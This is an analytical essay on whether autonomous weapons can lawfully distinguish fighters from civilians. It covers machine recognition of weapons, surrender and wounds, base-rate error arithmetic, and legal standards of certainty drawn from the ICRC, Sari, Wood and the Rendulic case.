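In one respect machines are better able to wait than soldiers. Trabucco and Heller cite Ronald Arkin's argument that a robot with no instinct for self-preservation can take the time to learn more about a target, even if the delay gets the robot destroyed. Frightened soldiers tend to shoot early and make many mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles that American forces lost. Experiments have also found that people who have a gun to use are more likely to see guns in other people's hands, which would put the women with sickles at greater risk. Trabucco and Heller attribute nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war to human misidentification. That figure probably covers only harm done by American and allied forces, since insurgent bombs also killed great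 numbers of civilians.

Feelings may also make soldiers reluctant to kill. Sharkey (2012) cites the army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Historians have questioned whether Marshall had evidence for those numbers. But if some soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with machines removes that restraint as well as their fear.

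Wood's comparison with human soldiers also leaves out their ability to investigate. Soldiers who are unsure whether a man is a combatant can shout a warning, walk closer, question his neighbours or arrest him, and may learn enough to decide. A loitering munition can only strike or keep circling. Engineers could give a machine some of a soldier's options, and certain South Korean sentry guns can reportedly issue verbal warnings and recognise several signs of surrender. Without such options, a machine that recognises objects as well as a soldier does would still have less information about the people in front of it.

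Who bears the risk of waiting depends on the machine's job. A drone on its own can let the other side shoot first, but if it is guarding a convoy, the first bullet may hit someone in the convoy. The rule also prevents lawful attacks on standing members of an armed group who are not fighting at that moment. An army that waited for each of them to open fire would let them choose when and where to fight, so commanders are unlikely to accept the rule for offensive weapons unless someone compels them to.

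Several important hostile acts would never trigger the weapon. Wood lists serving as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to fighting units and laying improvised bombs. These can all amount to direct participation, and he accepts that a cautious program would treat the people doing them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. This caution is lawful, but it makes the weapon much less useful against an insurgency. A man burying a roadside bomb looks much like a man mending a drain, and roadside bombs killed more American troops in Iraq than gunfire did.

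The rule could also lead to unlawful killings. The shopkeeper who fires at looting soldiers keeps his protection, but the weapon might strike him because he is pointing a gun at troops. Wood's test also covers threats to protected people. If two villagers draw guns on each other over a debt, each is threatening a civilian, so the weapon might strike either of them, although their quarrel has nothing to do with the war and is a matter for the police. Wood thinks the test is unlikely to select protected people. That is plausible for someone shooting at a patrol in open country, but much less plausible in towns where residents keep guns because nobody else will protect them.

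### When protection returns

The hold-fire rule governs when a weapon may start attacking someone, but the ICRC's objection is mostly about when the weapon must stop, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. A soldier who lowers a rifle before raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines for treatment, which can resemble an advance. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate or communicate. The ICRC argues that nobody can list every such sign in advance and that a target profile is unlikely to allow for all of them.

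This is a serious problem for the hold-fire rule. Gaps in a list of hostile acts do not endanger the person in view, because they only cause the weapon to spare a fighter. But a gap in the list of protective signs may lead the weapon to kill someone who has surrendered or lies wounded, even if it is otherwise cautious about whom to attack.

Wood answers that users of a weapon with poor sensors should be held to the same lower standard as a helicopter crew. He also suggests using some weapons only for single strikes, so that they cannot return to kill the people they have wounded. This would help, though a munition already diving might still hit a man who had just thrown away his rifle. The danger is greater with swarms. The ICRC warns that repeated strikes by machines unable to recognise surrender or wounds could leave no one alive, which may breach a separate ban on fighting on the basis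 that there will be no survivors.

The ICRC is less convincing when it says that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture, because it offers no comparison of soldiers and machines. Trabucco and Heller are right to treat this as an empirical question. They propose breaking each legal rule into the recognition tasks it requires, then measuring how well people and machines perform them. A machine will sometimes get it wrong because no list can be complete, but soldiers have no complete list either.

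### How far the conclusion reaches

If all four premises are true, armies may not lawfully use autonomous weapons against people in places where fighters look like civilians. The argument does not rule out a ship's Phalanx or a munition that homes in on radars, since using them does not require judging anyone's conduct. It also does not rule out a weapon that strikes uniformed troops on a front from which the civilians have fled.

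The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further and bans all autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Because this ban would also cover attacks on uniformed soldiers, the ICRC needs other reasons for it, and cites the difficulty of recognising when someone is surrendering or wounded and the history of anti-personnel mines. Those reasons may be sufficient, but they apply whether or not the enemy has soldiers.

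Wood accepts much of the narrower conclusion. He agrees that the law forbids using some weapons in places where they cannot carry out the necessary recognition. But he disagrees with critics who think that every target profile must fail among people without uniforms. A profile limited to people firing on troops might pass. If it did, the premise that machines cannot judge conduct reliably enough would be false for that use. Whether it passes depends on how certain the law requires an attacker to be, and on how well machines recognise weapons, gestures and wounds outside a laboratory.

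## What machines can recognise in people

A weapon designed to fire only after someone opens fire must recognise a person, a rifle and the direction in which the rifle points. It must also stop when the person surrenders or falls wounded. A machine can fail for two reasons. Its software may misidentify an object, for example by mistaking a mop for a rifle, though better cameras and models make such errors rarer. The sensor data may also lack the fact that determines whether the person may be attacked, which better image recognition cannot fix. A film of a man carrying stolen rifles out of an army base does not show whom he stole them for.

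### People and uniforms

Finding people in a picture is the easiest of these tasks, but machines still do it badly in settings their training did not cover. The usual tool is an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a label and a score. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on military footage that no public model could have been trained on. The 3,316 frames came from drones over a French military site and from cameras on the ground in Norway. Some of the footage showed snow or rain, and trees hid parts of some targets. The detectors only had to label each object as a person or a vehicle, and both tanks and family cars counted as vehicles. The best detector had an average precision of nearly 30 percent.

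Average precision is a combined score out of 100 that drops when the detector misses something, raises a false alarm or puts a box in the wrong place, so it is not the share of people that a detector finds. A score near 30 is still poor for such a simple question. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but all of them did poorly on small objects seen from the air, because these cover so few pixels. The detectors worked on pictures 640 pixels wide. If such a picture covers 100 metres of ground, a person's shoulders span about three pixels, and a rifle is about six pixels long and much less than one pixel thick. Engineers can use a sharper camera and search the picture piece by piece, but this takes more time and computing power.

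Liezenga and colleagues also retrained the detectors on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. This raised the detectors' scores on aerial pictures but lowered them on pictures taken from the ground. The team concluded that military detectors still need training on military footage. An army therefore cannot assume that a weapon's test results from one country will hold in another.

Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, set an easier test, because they trained and tested a small detector on the same collection of 1,700 drone pictures. The pictures had seven labels, including "soldier". The team ran the detector on four altered versions of the pictures, which imitated greyscale, thermal and night-vision cameras and a light haze. Depending on the version, between 62 and 75 percent of the detector's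 boxes were correct, and it found between 56 and 67 percent of the objects. Both figures were lowest in haze. They are averages over all seven labels, so the results for soldiers alone may be better or worse.

These results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform with real night cameras. The thermal pictures were recoloured ordinary photographs, which contain no information about heat, and a real infrared camera may make a warm body much easier to detect in the dark. The bigger problem for distinction is that the collection has no label for civilians, so the detector never had to tell them from soldiers. If a farmer walked into view, it could only ignore him or label him a soldier.

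Recognising a uniform is harder than finding a person, but it is still mostly a matter of perception. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites publications from 2016 and 2020 for the claim that machines can already match clothing to an enemy's combat dress. This is plausible for a clear picture taken at close range. In Ukraine, though, soldiers on both sides wear similar camouflage and often tell each other apart by strips of coloured tape. Medics also wear uniforms, but the law protects them. The red cross on a medic's armband, perhaps ten centimetres across, would be smaller than one pixel in the picture described above.

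### Weapons and aim

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggested that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of the radar echo of a firearm. A wooden mop would not trigger such a system. But the system could not tell an armed civilian, such as a shepherd with an old rifle, from a fighter, so it works only where civilians do not carry guns.

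To recognise that someone is aiming, software has to find the barrel, work out its direction in three dimensions from a flat image, and have data on where friendly troops are. The direction of a long barrel may be fairly clear from above. A rifle is hardest to see when it is aimed at the machine itself, because it then appears to the camera as a small dark spot.

The two soldiers in the ICRC's example, one lowering a rifle to surrender and the other about to shoulder it, may look alike in a single frame. A second or two of video would usually separate them, since one rifle ends up on the ground and the other against a shoulder. Confusing them is therefore largely an error of perception, which engineers can reduce if the weapon has time to keep observing. A shot is easier to detect than aiming because it produces a flash and a bang, and armies have used microphones to locate gunfire for years,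 but neither a camera nor a microphone can detect why the person fired.

### Surrender

Raising the hands is the best-known gesture of surrender and one of the simplest for a machine to detect at close range. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) describes a robot that can steer towards a person with a raised hand. Its makers sorted their training pictures by a single rule, counting a hand as raised if either wrist was above the head. They then retrained a standard detector to find people in that pose, and a weapon could apply the same rule.

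Distance makes the task harder. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) describes a system that extended the range at which a drone could read hand signals from five metres to ten, the furthest its developers had found for any such model. Raised arms are visible from much further away than the hand shapes this system had to read, but munitions often observe people from hundreds of metres. Some gesture research also uses very few participants. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) uses a 2021 drone system for rescue work, whose developers had filmed six participants, as its case of flawed research. Footage of six volunteers making agreed signals is a poor guide to how exhausted soldiers in torn winter clothing will behave.

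The same pose can also mean different things in different settings, so a detector could recognise a pose perfectly without identifying its meaning. *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a set of hand signals that lets rescue workers direct a robot, uses raised hands for "I need help" and both hands pointing to the head for "come to me", but on a battlefield either might be a surrender.

Sparrow's argument depends on this gap between a gesture and what it means. He analyses surrender as three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that the enemy would be negligent to miss it. Someone who signals surrender sincerely and properly becomes protected by the act of signalling, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. People are very good at reading one another's intentions, but Sparrow expected machines to find it extremely hard. His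 forecast that reliable recognition might be decades away deserves little weight now, because he wrote before modern vision-language models existed, but his analysis of surrender does not depend on that forecast.

Wood points out that soldiers must express surrender clearly. This resolves most of Sparrow's difficulty when a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands in plain view. It helps less with unusual signals, because customs vary between countries and types of unit. Wood also writes that machines can reliably recognise such gestures and that some weapons already do. For the second claim, he cites two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, but he says only that the guns are "claimed" to have this ability and gives no error rates. Recognising surrender is also easier for a gun that watches a border strip from a fixed post than for a drone over a village.

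States disagree over whether a white flag means surrender or only a request to negotiate. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an attacker may not fire on an envoy who comes under a white flag to negotiate, so a weapon programmed to spare the person carrying the flag follows the law on either reading. The disagreement matters more for the rest of the unit, who have not surrendered if the flag is only a request to negotiate, and a camera that recognises the flag cannot determine which meaning was intended.

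False surrender is another problem that better recognition does not solve. If a machine always spares people with their hands up, fighters can raise their hands whenever it appears and resume fighting once it leaves. Sparrow points out that to resist this trick, a weapon would have to tell real intentions from feigned ones. Its designers could instead let it be fooled and have it record the scene, so that people can later prosecute anyone who faked surrender. This protects soldiers who genuinely surrender, but it gives the enemy an easy defence and would make the weapon much less useful.

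A machine that recognises surrender may still be unable to take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that if no troops are near enough to do so, soldiers who have surrendered to the machine may rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which would be disastrous for soldiers who surrender sincerely.

### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

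Soldiers in Ukraine have been able to surrender to a machine when a person was watching through its camera. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced the first surrender to ground robots, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). Explosive robots had struck a Russian position, and when another approached, the survivors gave themselves up.

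A better-documented case followed near Lyman in January 2026. Film from the manufacturer shows three Russian soldiers approaching an armed robot one at a time, taking off their gear and lying down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the machine autonomous. But Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* and the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* both describe the same model as remotely operated. If they are right, an operator recognised the surrender, and the film is not evidence that software can.

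Other reports show people doing the same work. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* describes drone operators who kept surrendering soldiers in view and guided them to Ukrainian lines, where troops took them into custody. In another case, a drone broadcast a demand to lay down arms. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports that a ground robot carried a prisoner from the front to members of Ukraine's security service. So a machine can help with custody if people are there to receive the prisoner.

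The largest claim dates from October 2026, when Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, reported for CNN that more than 250 Russians had surrendered during an operation behind Russian lines. Ukraine dropped armed robots there, and people steered the robots from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the number. Most of these accounts come from Ukrainian units, officials or manufacturers, who have little reason to publish film of a soldier whose attempt to surrender failed, so the accounts cannot be used to calculate an error rate even for the human operators.

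### Avoiding the need to recognise surrender

Sparrow considers several ways to manage without reliable recognition of surrender. Designers could limit a weapon to people who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. But enemy troops would learn to stop shooting whenever it came near, which they may lawfully do. Another option is beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. These might work for ships and tanks, but insurgents are unlikely to carry them, and a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender unless weapons also recognised the older signals.

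Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting in which surrender is easy to see. A surrendering tank crew, for example, typically turns the gun to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine can surrender by surfacing with its crew on deck. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry and irregular fighters in towns, and this solution would leave fighting them to human soldiers.

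The time between launch and impact also matters. An operator who fires at a few targets already in view can check for surrender first. Sparrow compares a weapon on this "tight leash" to a torpedo, which may run for many minutes. The crew that fired it commits no crime if the target surrenders on the way. A weapon on a "long leash" may search a wide area for hours and strike someone whom nobody has checked. Sparrow leaves open whether such a weapon must recognise surrender as well as real soldiers do, as well as careful soldiers do, or almost perfectly.

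### Wounds and intentions

A picture may show a wound clearly without showing whether the soldier can still defend himself, which is what matters in law. A soldier lying still may be unconscious, dead, asleep or waiting to shoot. An enemy may lawfully attack a sleeping soldier but not an unconscious one, and the two look alike from the air. A sensor that detected breathing could not tell them apart either.

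Designers can avoid part of this problem by making the system spare anyone who is lying still and not holding a weapon. It would spare many sleeping soldiers, but it would seldom strike someone who had fainted. This rule helps less with a wounded man who is still gripping his rifle, or one who is crawling towards enemy lines for treatment. Longer observation may show whether he is trying to fight, but a munition that is already diving cannot observe him for long.

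Intention is the hardest thing to recognise because it is often not visible in images. Suppose one thief takes rifles for himself and another takes them for an armed group, and the films of the two thefts are identical. A program that has only the film to go on must treat both thieves alike, so if it strikes one it strikes both. It might estimate which motive is more common among such thieves, but that would not show why a particular man took the rifles.

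More information can sometimes supply the missing fact. For example, an intercepted call might reveal who ordered the theft. Israel's Lavender system reportedly rates how likely people are to belong to armed groups by drawing on many kinds of data, so it uses more information than a camera provides. But it still infers membership from patterns, which may also fit people who live or work near members.

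### Large models, small models and deception

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and can answer questions about a scene. It might describe a woman cutting grass where a simple detector reports only a person and a long object. That could prevent many errors of perception, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ChromouVQA* that such models struggled with shapes hidden in coloured patterns like the dot plates used to test for colour blindness. The patterns were artificial and the models are now a year old, so this is weak evidence about how today's best models would handle a camouflaged soldier.

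Vision-language models can also help engineers find out why a smaller classifier fails. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used them to group pictures and describe what each group had in common. The method found faults that the team had deliberately added to civilian pictures. It grouped military pictures by surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped, so it was harder to tell which feature mattered. An army could use such a method before sending a weapon somewhere new.

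The strongest models run in data centres, while a small munition must carry its own computer and battery. The detector that Shuvo and colleagues tested took about ten milliseconds per picture and is one of a range designed for modest hardware. A weapon could send its pictures to a larger model by radio, but it could also send them to a person over the same link. When jamming cuts the link, the weapon has only the model on board. Sparrow counts operating without communications among the main advantages of autonomous weapons, so armies most want autonomy where the best models are least available. Small models will improve, but what a data-centre model can do today is a poor guide to what a cheap drone can do.

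An enemy will also try to deceive the weapon's model. In 2019 researchers in Belgium hid people from a widely used detector by giving them a brightly coloured printed card to hold. Newer detectors may resist that card. The ICRC warns that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy can mislead a sensor with smoke or a false radio signal without knowing anything about its software.

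Hiding fighters from a weapon mostly reduces its military value. Tricks that draw its fire onto civilians are much worse, such as placing a decoy that emits a military signal beside a school. Less obviously, hiding fighters can also raise the share of civilians among the people the weapon attacks. Fighters who learn what triggers it can wrap their rifles in a carpet or sling them out of sight, while a farmer who doesn't know the target profile keeps carrying his hoe over his shoulder. The weapon then misses more fighters but mistakes as many civilians for fighters as before.

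### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags if fighters are rare. Imagine that one surveys 10,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters. It flags 95 percent of the fighters, or about 47, and correctly clears 98 percent of the civilians. The remaining 2 percent of 9,950 civilians is 199 people. The share of its flags that are right is therefore

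47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 199) = 19 percent.

For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about five civilians, so it would have to clear about 99.95 percent of them. If nobody in the area is a fighter, every flag is wrong, however accurate the classifier is.

| Situation | Civilians cleared | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fighters among 10,000 people | 98% | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |
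| 50 fighters among 10,000 people | 99.95% | 47.5 | 5 | about 90% |
| No fighters among 10,000 people | 98% | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| No fighters among 10,000 people | 99.95% | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The calculation assumes that the classifier checks each person once, that an error about one person does not make an error about another more likely, and that its error rates in the field match those in testing. If a weapon instead makes ten independent checks of each person and strikes after any single flag, the share of civilians it flags rises from 2 to about 18 percent, or more than 1,800 people. If it makes two independent checks and strikes only when both produce a flag, it would strike about 45 fighters and four civilians, so 92 percent of the people it strikes would be fighters.

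That second result is too optimistic to rely on, because the looks are unlikely to be independent. A hoe that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble it in the next, and if the errors repeat exactly, the second look removes none of them. A view from another angle or a different kind of sensor would help more. Errors may also cluster by place, so a detector that works well over a dry town could make many mistakes at once after snow falls.

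Waiting for a hostile act does not automatically improve these figures. Suppose that ten of the 50 fighters are shooting at a patrol, and the software searches all 10,000 people for anyone shooting. It now has fewer people to find, so with the same error rates it would correctly flag nine or ten people and wrongly flag about 200. Fewer than 5 percent of its flags would be right. To reach 90 percent, it would have to correctly clear about 99.99 percent of the people who are not shooting. That may be achievable, since gunfire is far more distinctive than membership of an armed group, but testers would have to demonstrate it.

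Waiting helps much more if the shots narrow the search. Suppose that microphones trace the gunfire to a building with 30 people in it, ten of whom are shooting. The same error rates then give nine or ten correct flags and less than one false flag on average, so about 96 percent of flags are correct. The weapon would not search for the other 40 fighters, and it would not search at all if nobody fired. But a flag counts as correct here whenever the person is shooting, even if that person is a shopkeeper defending his shop against looting soldiers.

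## How certain an attacker must be before using a machine

If a weapon strikes everyone it identifies as a target and 96 percent of those identifications are correct, about one in 25 people it strikes is the wrong person. No treaty gives a percentage at which such a weapon becomes lawful to use. Writers on autonomous weapons apply three standards, often without saying which. The strictest allows no foreseeable mistakes, so the user must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful. A more lenient standard requires the machine to do at least as well as a soldier would. Under the third, which courts and military manuals already apply to other weapons, the risk must be one that a reasonable commander would have accepted on the information available.

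### How much doubt the law allows

The governments that negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s rejected a version of the ICRC's draft that said attackers "shall ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. As Sari recounts, Britain objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute duty, and Belgium argued that precautions concern the means an attacker uses rather than the result. The final text, Article 57, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An attacker who does that and still hits a bus full of civilians has not broken the rule. This history is strong evidence that the present law does not ban all mistakes. It is weaker evidence against a ban on foreseeable mistakes, because an attacker who foresees a mistake can often avoid it by searching a smaller area or using another weapon.

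Governments also disagree about how much doubt may remain once an attacker has checked. Sari collects these positions from military manuals and from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol:

| Source | Certainty required before an attack |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
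| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | No substantial doubt |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation |

Many lawyers consider the commentary unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Norway's test, taken literally, would permit an attack on someone with a 49 percent chance of being a civilian. The imagined classifier that searched 10,000 people for 50 fighters would fail even this test, because only 19 percent of the people it flagged were fighters.

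Sari agrees with the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss that the required level of certainty should vary with the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would do. A commander could then act on weaker evidence against a rocket launcher that seems about to fire on a city than against a man standing beside a road. This is sensible for people, who can revise their judgement as events unfold. But an autonomous weapon applies the threshold it was given, so its users have to predict how much certainty each situation will require.

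The soldier standard has less support in the law's text. Wood applies it to uniforms, writing that a machine should recognise them about as well as a human combatant would in a similar situation. But no treaty sets a soldier's performance as the test, and the nearest support is the duty to take feasible precautions. Sari infers from this duty that if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must take part, other things being equal. That comparison matters only if people are available to verify the target. Outperforming a soldier is also not enough, because a machine might do better than a frightened soldier at night and still be far too unreliable for a crowded street.

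### The Rendulic rule

The best-known statement of the reasonable-commander standard comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In October 1944 he was withdrawing an army from Finland into northern Norway, with Soviet troops behind him. On Hitler's orders, he told his units to destroy the houses in the counties of Finnmark and Troms and drive out the inhabitants. He said he feared a Soviet advance, but it never came. After the war an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him alongside other senior officers. According to the law report *The Hostages Trial*, the case mainly concerned reprisal killings in occupied countries. In 1948 the judges acquitted him of the charges over Norway. They considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and held that his decision might have been faulty but was not criminal. Under the Rendulic rule, the law therefore judges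 commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

Rendulic probably did not deserve the acquittal. Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises research by historians and lawyers who found that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The plan came from the head of the German occupation, who had political reasons for emptying the north before Norway's exiled government returned. The prosecutors barely challenged Rendulic's account, and the judges accepted it. But the rule does not depend on whether the verdict was right, and states have since included it in their manuals and declarations.

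Hayashi stresses that an error must be reasonable as well as honest. Commanders who fail to check their information act unreasonably, however sincere they are. The rule therefore protects people who use autonomous weapons less than it first appears to. When a rifleman mistakes a mop for a gun, no one expects the mistake. But if an army's tests have shown that its drone confuses mops with guns, a commander who launches it knows, or should know, of the danger beforehand. Whether that commander is also guilty of a crime is a separate question.

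### A bomb or a drone

Wood's imagined attack on a command centre, which he calls "Urban HQ", shows how much depends on the choice of standard. The attacker expects the drone to shoot three to five civilians by mistake, so a ban on foreseeable mistakes would forbid using it. Careful soldiers would probably spare most of those people, so it might also fail the comparison with a soldier. Yet in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to use it:

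1. The command centre is a military objective so important that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths, a figure Wood picks for illustration.
2. A bomb would kill everyone inside, but no more than ten of them are usually civilians, so proportionality permits the bomb.
3. The drone would also kill every soldier inside, but fewer of the civilians.
4. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so as to minimise incidental civilian deaths.
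5. An attacker who has both weapons must therefore use the drone.

The bomb would also pose some risk to a few dozen people who work next door. Wood allows one exception, for a commander who needs to keep the drone intact for another mission.

Critics can challenge the fourth step because it concerns only incidental deaths. The bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone selects her and shoots. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians the object of attack, however few they are. If the cleaner is the object of an attack, the fact that the bomb would have killed more people does not make that attack lawful.

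Wood responds by asking who breaks the rule, and when. The commander launches the drone at the command centre, a lawful target. When the drone later selects the cleaner, no person is acting. Wood holds that a machine is not an agent and so cannot attack anyone. It carries out a process, much as a shell follows the path a gun crew set. He adds that a bomb is even less able than the drone to tell a cleaner from a soldier.

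This reply does not settle the matter, because if the drone merely carries out the commander's process, its tendency to shoot people with mops is part of what the commander chose. Suppose a commander sent soldiers into the building with orders to shoot anyone holding something long and thin, knowing that cleaners worked there. Few people would call the cleaners' deaths incidental just because the commander wanted to capture the building. The best defence of the drone is that an army storming any occupied building expects its soldiers to shoot some civilians by mistake, and lawyers do not usually regard the whole assault as an attack on civilians. But that defence assumes the soldiers do what is feasible to check whom they are shooting.

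The duty to take precautions therefore matters more here than whether the deaths count as incidental. In Wood's example, the drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress and makes its mistakes when it tries to recognise weapons. With weapon recognition switched off, it should still kill every soldier and spare nearly all the civilians. If the operators can switch it off, they would break the law by leaving it on, however the deaths are classified. They might also break the law by attacking during office hours if they could as easily wait until the office workers next door had gone home.

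If the operators cannot separate the two functions and have no better weapon or moment, Wood's conclusion is hard to dispute, because a commander barred from using the drone could still use a bomb. Some scholars would ban the bomb too, because they hold that an attacker who can destroy a building only by killing the civilians inside is attacking those civilians. Wood also attributes this view to the International Criminal Court, but he rejects it because it would reward armies that take hostages.

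### Judging strikes in advance

The ICRC holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. Its test therefore requires users to judge that every possible strike would be lawful when they activate the weapon, before it starts selecting targets. The ICRC draws support from the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment somebody lays a mine. Users must also account for every reasonably foreseeable change between then and the strike. The ICRC thinks they can do so only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same. An enemy warship will probably still be a lawful target in an hour, but a hotel where troops are staying may not be.

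The ICRC words this test in two ways. It says in one place that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, and in another that they need only be "reasonably satisfied" that the use will not amount to an indiscriminate attack. The softer wording fits the Protocol better. Taken literally, the stricter wording would forbid even the Phalanx, because no crew can be certain that a stray aircraft won't trigger it.

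Sari objects that activation is the wrong moment at which to complete the judgement. He divides target verification into four elements:

1. Attackers gather information about a possible target and its surroundings.
2. They assess how reliable that information is.
3. They decide how the law classifies the target, which Sari calls legal characterisation.
4. They confirm that the thing they are about to strike is the thing they have checked, which he calls individuation.

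In a planned air strike, different people do this work at different times. Staff at a headquarters compile a file on a building and test their sources, and a legal adviser helps them decide whether the building is a military objective. Days or weeks later, just before the strike, someone confirms that the building in view is the one in the file. This last step is possible only when there is a particular building to look at. Similarly, an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still has to work out whether the shape on a screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in a 2009 appeal judgment against Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks by the general character of the zones he had shelled, and looked instead at who was hit in each incident.

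How much of this work passes to the machine depends on the weapon. With the Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build the library of signals and set how close a match must be. The munition largely handles the other three elements. Sari considers this a modest delegation because the signal that triggers the strike is also the feature that defines the category of target. The Harpy dives as soon as it has a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Its users still depend heavily on the library because, as Wood notes, weapons of this kind can home in on civilian radars.

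Sari's contrasting case is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a camera and image-recognition software. In normal use, a pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and divides the attack among them. People still settle the legal categories beforehand, but the weapon does much more of the remaining work. It relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, and it must keep track of a vehicle between detecting and striking it. If it could also adjust its own target profiles in use, it would begin to change the legal judgement that people had made.

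The ICRC accepts that some weapons that select their own targets can be lawful. Sari thinks it must therefore either let machines make some legal judgements or require people to make them all and conclude, as the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti have argued, that no such weapon can be lawful. Sari would let machines make some of these judgements. He argues that a program applies the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level. He would even allow a machine to carry out all four elements if it is reliable enough and if the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would outweigh the civilian harm that waiting would prevent.

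The ICRC partly answers this, because it allows machines to perform technical tasks as long as people judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful. The user of a Harpy would then judge the method and leave the munition to apply it, which is close to what Sari describes. They disagree more clearly about an ambulance that parks beside the radar after launch. On the ICRC's view, the user should have foreseen this and limited the mission accordingly. Sari's view is that no one could complete the proportionality assessment until the weapon had chosen that radar, so the weapon must send its sensor data to a person, weigh the harm itself or break off the attack. He accepts that current AI cannot weigh the harm well enough, and that breaking off whenever civilians or their property might be harmed would make the weapon much less useful.

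Sari is right that the duty continues after activation, since the Protocol also requires attackers to cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not military. His claim about the presumption is weaker when the target is a person. A confidence score measures how closely an image fits a target profile, whereas the presumption concerns doubt about whether someone is a civilian. A 99 percent confidence score that an image shows a man with a rifle might provide no evidence about whether he belongs to an armed group.

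### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, accepts that robots will make mistakes but expects them to behave better than soldiers. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it can carry better sensors than human eyes and combine reports from more sources before it fires. It would also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

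His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health and battlefield ethics of troops in Iraq. Among the figures Arkin quotes are these:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
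| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Another 17 percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Very angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants.

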